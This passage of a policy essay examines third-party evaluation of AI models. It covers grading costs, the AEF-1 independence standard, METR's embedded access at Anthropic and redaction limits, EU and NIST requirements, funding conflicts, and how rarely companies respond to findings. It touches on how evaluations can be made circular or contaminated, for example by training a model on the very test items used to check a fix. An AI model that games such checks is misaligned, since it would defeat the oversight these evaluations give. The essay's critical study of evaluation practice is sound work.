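Some checks cost very little. Han and Kim's verdicts cost about 0.4 cents each, and at that rate a second model could re-grade 200 chatbot answers on ten criteria for about $8. RAND's assistants cost about $6.40 per essay, so having one person grade the same 200 answers might cost up to $1,300, and probably less, because the answers are shorter than essays.

New human work costs far more. GAUGE's 55 participants made 165 attempts, and the median attempt took between 200 and 273 minutes, depending on the group, for a total of very roughly 700 hours of paid time. For an outside investigation of a company, METR needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

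A small team can't do all of this for every change to a system prompt. It could use a second model routinely, have people grade a sample before a release, and save outside rubrics and replications for claims that customers or regulators will rely on.

### Outsiders who use the company's own measure

Suppose an outside firm reruns the evaluation with the chatbot team's answers, rubric and grading model. Even if the firm's staff are independent, they will get roughly the same 3.5-point gain. They might catch an arithmetic mistake, a missing batch of answers or fraud, which is useful, but they would not detect the rubric gain or the grader gain, because only the people running the test have changed.

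The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, makes a similar distinction. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they apply independent methods. Companies commission both kinds. OpenAI describes some of its outside testing as open-ended work in which the testers use their own methods. It gives METR's measurement of GPT-5's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) as an example.

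An assessment can confirm a company's conclusion and still be highly critical of its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The report relied partly on a survey about how the model was used inside the company. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An evaluator with only the company's survey could have rejected the argument but couldn't have determined whether the conclusion was true.

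METR's later study of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models shows how much the choice of measure can matter. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR produced both estimates, so its independence couldn't show which was better. It was right to try a broader comparison and report the lower figure.

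### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and letter

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, has criticised a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, wants to set rules for third-party evaluation. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the network, according to its *Governance*.

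In December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard with a checklist for evaluators to complete. According to the passages quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the company that provides a system must not have organisational or financial control over its evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including whether any staff on the evaluation currently work for the provider or a direct competitor. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters.

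The Forum followed this with an open letter in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
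2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
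5. Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories would let a company redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for evaluators that might do the embedded work, so they have an interest in companies accepting it, but they also know which restrictions hinder evaluation.

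These conditions mostly concern who the evaluators are and what they can see, and none covers who should write the rubric. The ban on retaliation comes closest, because it would protect evaluators who choose their own reasonable methods. An organisation could meet all five conditions and still run the company's tests with the company's judge, though full access would make this circularity easier to notice.

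### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the evidence and report their conclusions.

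Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

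METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. The letter's signatories might not object to these redactions, since their list of exceptions includes intellectual property.

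In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

A company that can redact or delay an evaluator's report has much less power than one that writes the rubric and grades the answers, because it can't turn a bad result into a good one. But if it can remove the evidence and leave the conclusion, outsiders can't re-grade the answers and have to trust the evaluator much as they previously had to trust the company.

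### What official bodies ask of evaluators

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply, including by involving external evaluators. The code is fairly general about access, which should be "appropriate". The EU's AI Office is now trying to define a suitable evaluator more precisely. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

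*Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the European Commission's introduction to the workshop report, proposes that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, skill in testing models, and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants liked the proposal overall but raised some concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office may still change its views. Like the Forum's letter, these requirements apply to the evaluator, so a highly rated evaluator could still use a provider's rubric.

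NIST, the US government's standards agency, has outlined a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI. It would be a general framework to help organisations choose methods that suit their systems and purposes, and NIST does not expect it to prescribe particular ones. NIST also plans to submit the draft to an international standards body, where NIST would have no more influence than other contributors. Leaving the choice of methods open makes sense while they are changing so quickly, but the chatbot team could probably follow such a framework and still write the rubric, the intervention and the grader.

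### Objections about money, jobs and access

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members are too close to the industry to count as independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator had a name like "Cleaner Futures". METR's own policy sets a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

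*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more specific case against METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

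These ties are real, and research on allegiance in psychotherapy suggests that results often lean towards what researchers already believe. But METR's published work doesn't look as if Anthropic controls it. METR called the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Bak-Coleman's main point still holds despite this evidence, because it concerns whether the public will trust such arrangements as well as whether anyone has distorted a result.

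Bak-Coleman identifies a gap in AEF-1 that would be easy to close. The checklist asks whether evaluators work for the provider at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures that one of the people on its assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A less candid evaluator could complete the same checklist without mentioning such talks.

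Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue its assessment. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But a conflict of this kind could make an evaluator too harsh, a risk people tend to forget when they worry only about leniency.

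One reply to these objections is that few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them will have worked for AI companies. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* compares this to financial regulation, and thinks critics should judge evaluators' specific decisions rather than infer wrongdoing from their associations. This is fair when readers can inspect the decisions, but it works less well when a company has redacted most of the best evidence, because readers have little to go on besides the evaluator's reputation and associations.

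The same commenter thought evaluators' fear of losing access was a much better criticism. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this, and Gyges notes that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. An evaluator can protect its next invitation without falsifying anything, by choosing a gentler question or accepting the company's rubric without much argument. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, but a company can always give another reason for wanting a different evaluator next year.

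A body that companies don't control could reduce this pressure by choosing and paying the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation to handle accreditation and funding, because safety claims currently depend on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they selected. It could usefully adopt a check from education's What Works Clearinghouse, which considers both who made a test and whether the test unfairly matches the lessons.

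### Whether access leads to evidence, and evidence to action

Access is a way to get evidence, but an evaluator can spend months inside a company and still have no good test of what it wants to know. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is therefore a fair warning about the new arrangements. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, wants expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. METR's study of Anthropic's progress supports these concerns. METR and Anthropic's own researchers saw much of the same confidential evidence, and both remained very unsure how to interpret it.

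Companies and policymakers may also fail to act on good evidence. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of their findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a broader set of 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

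The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and linked it to the finding, so an unannounced fix would count as no response. The researchers conclude that public evidence of companies responding consistently is limited, and their data can't support a stronger conclusion. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those regulators have for food, drugs and transport.

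Checking a fix requires new test items, or the circularity will return. Suppose an evaluator finds 50 questions on which the chatbot is confidently wrong, and the company trains the chatbot on those questions. A perfect score on the same 50 would show little, as when Anthropic trained Claude on dilemmas like those in its test. The evaluator should withhold some questions from its original report and write others after the company says it has finished.
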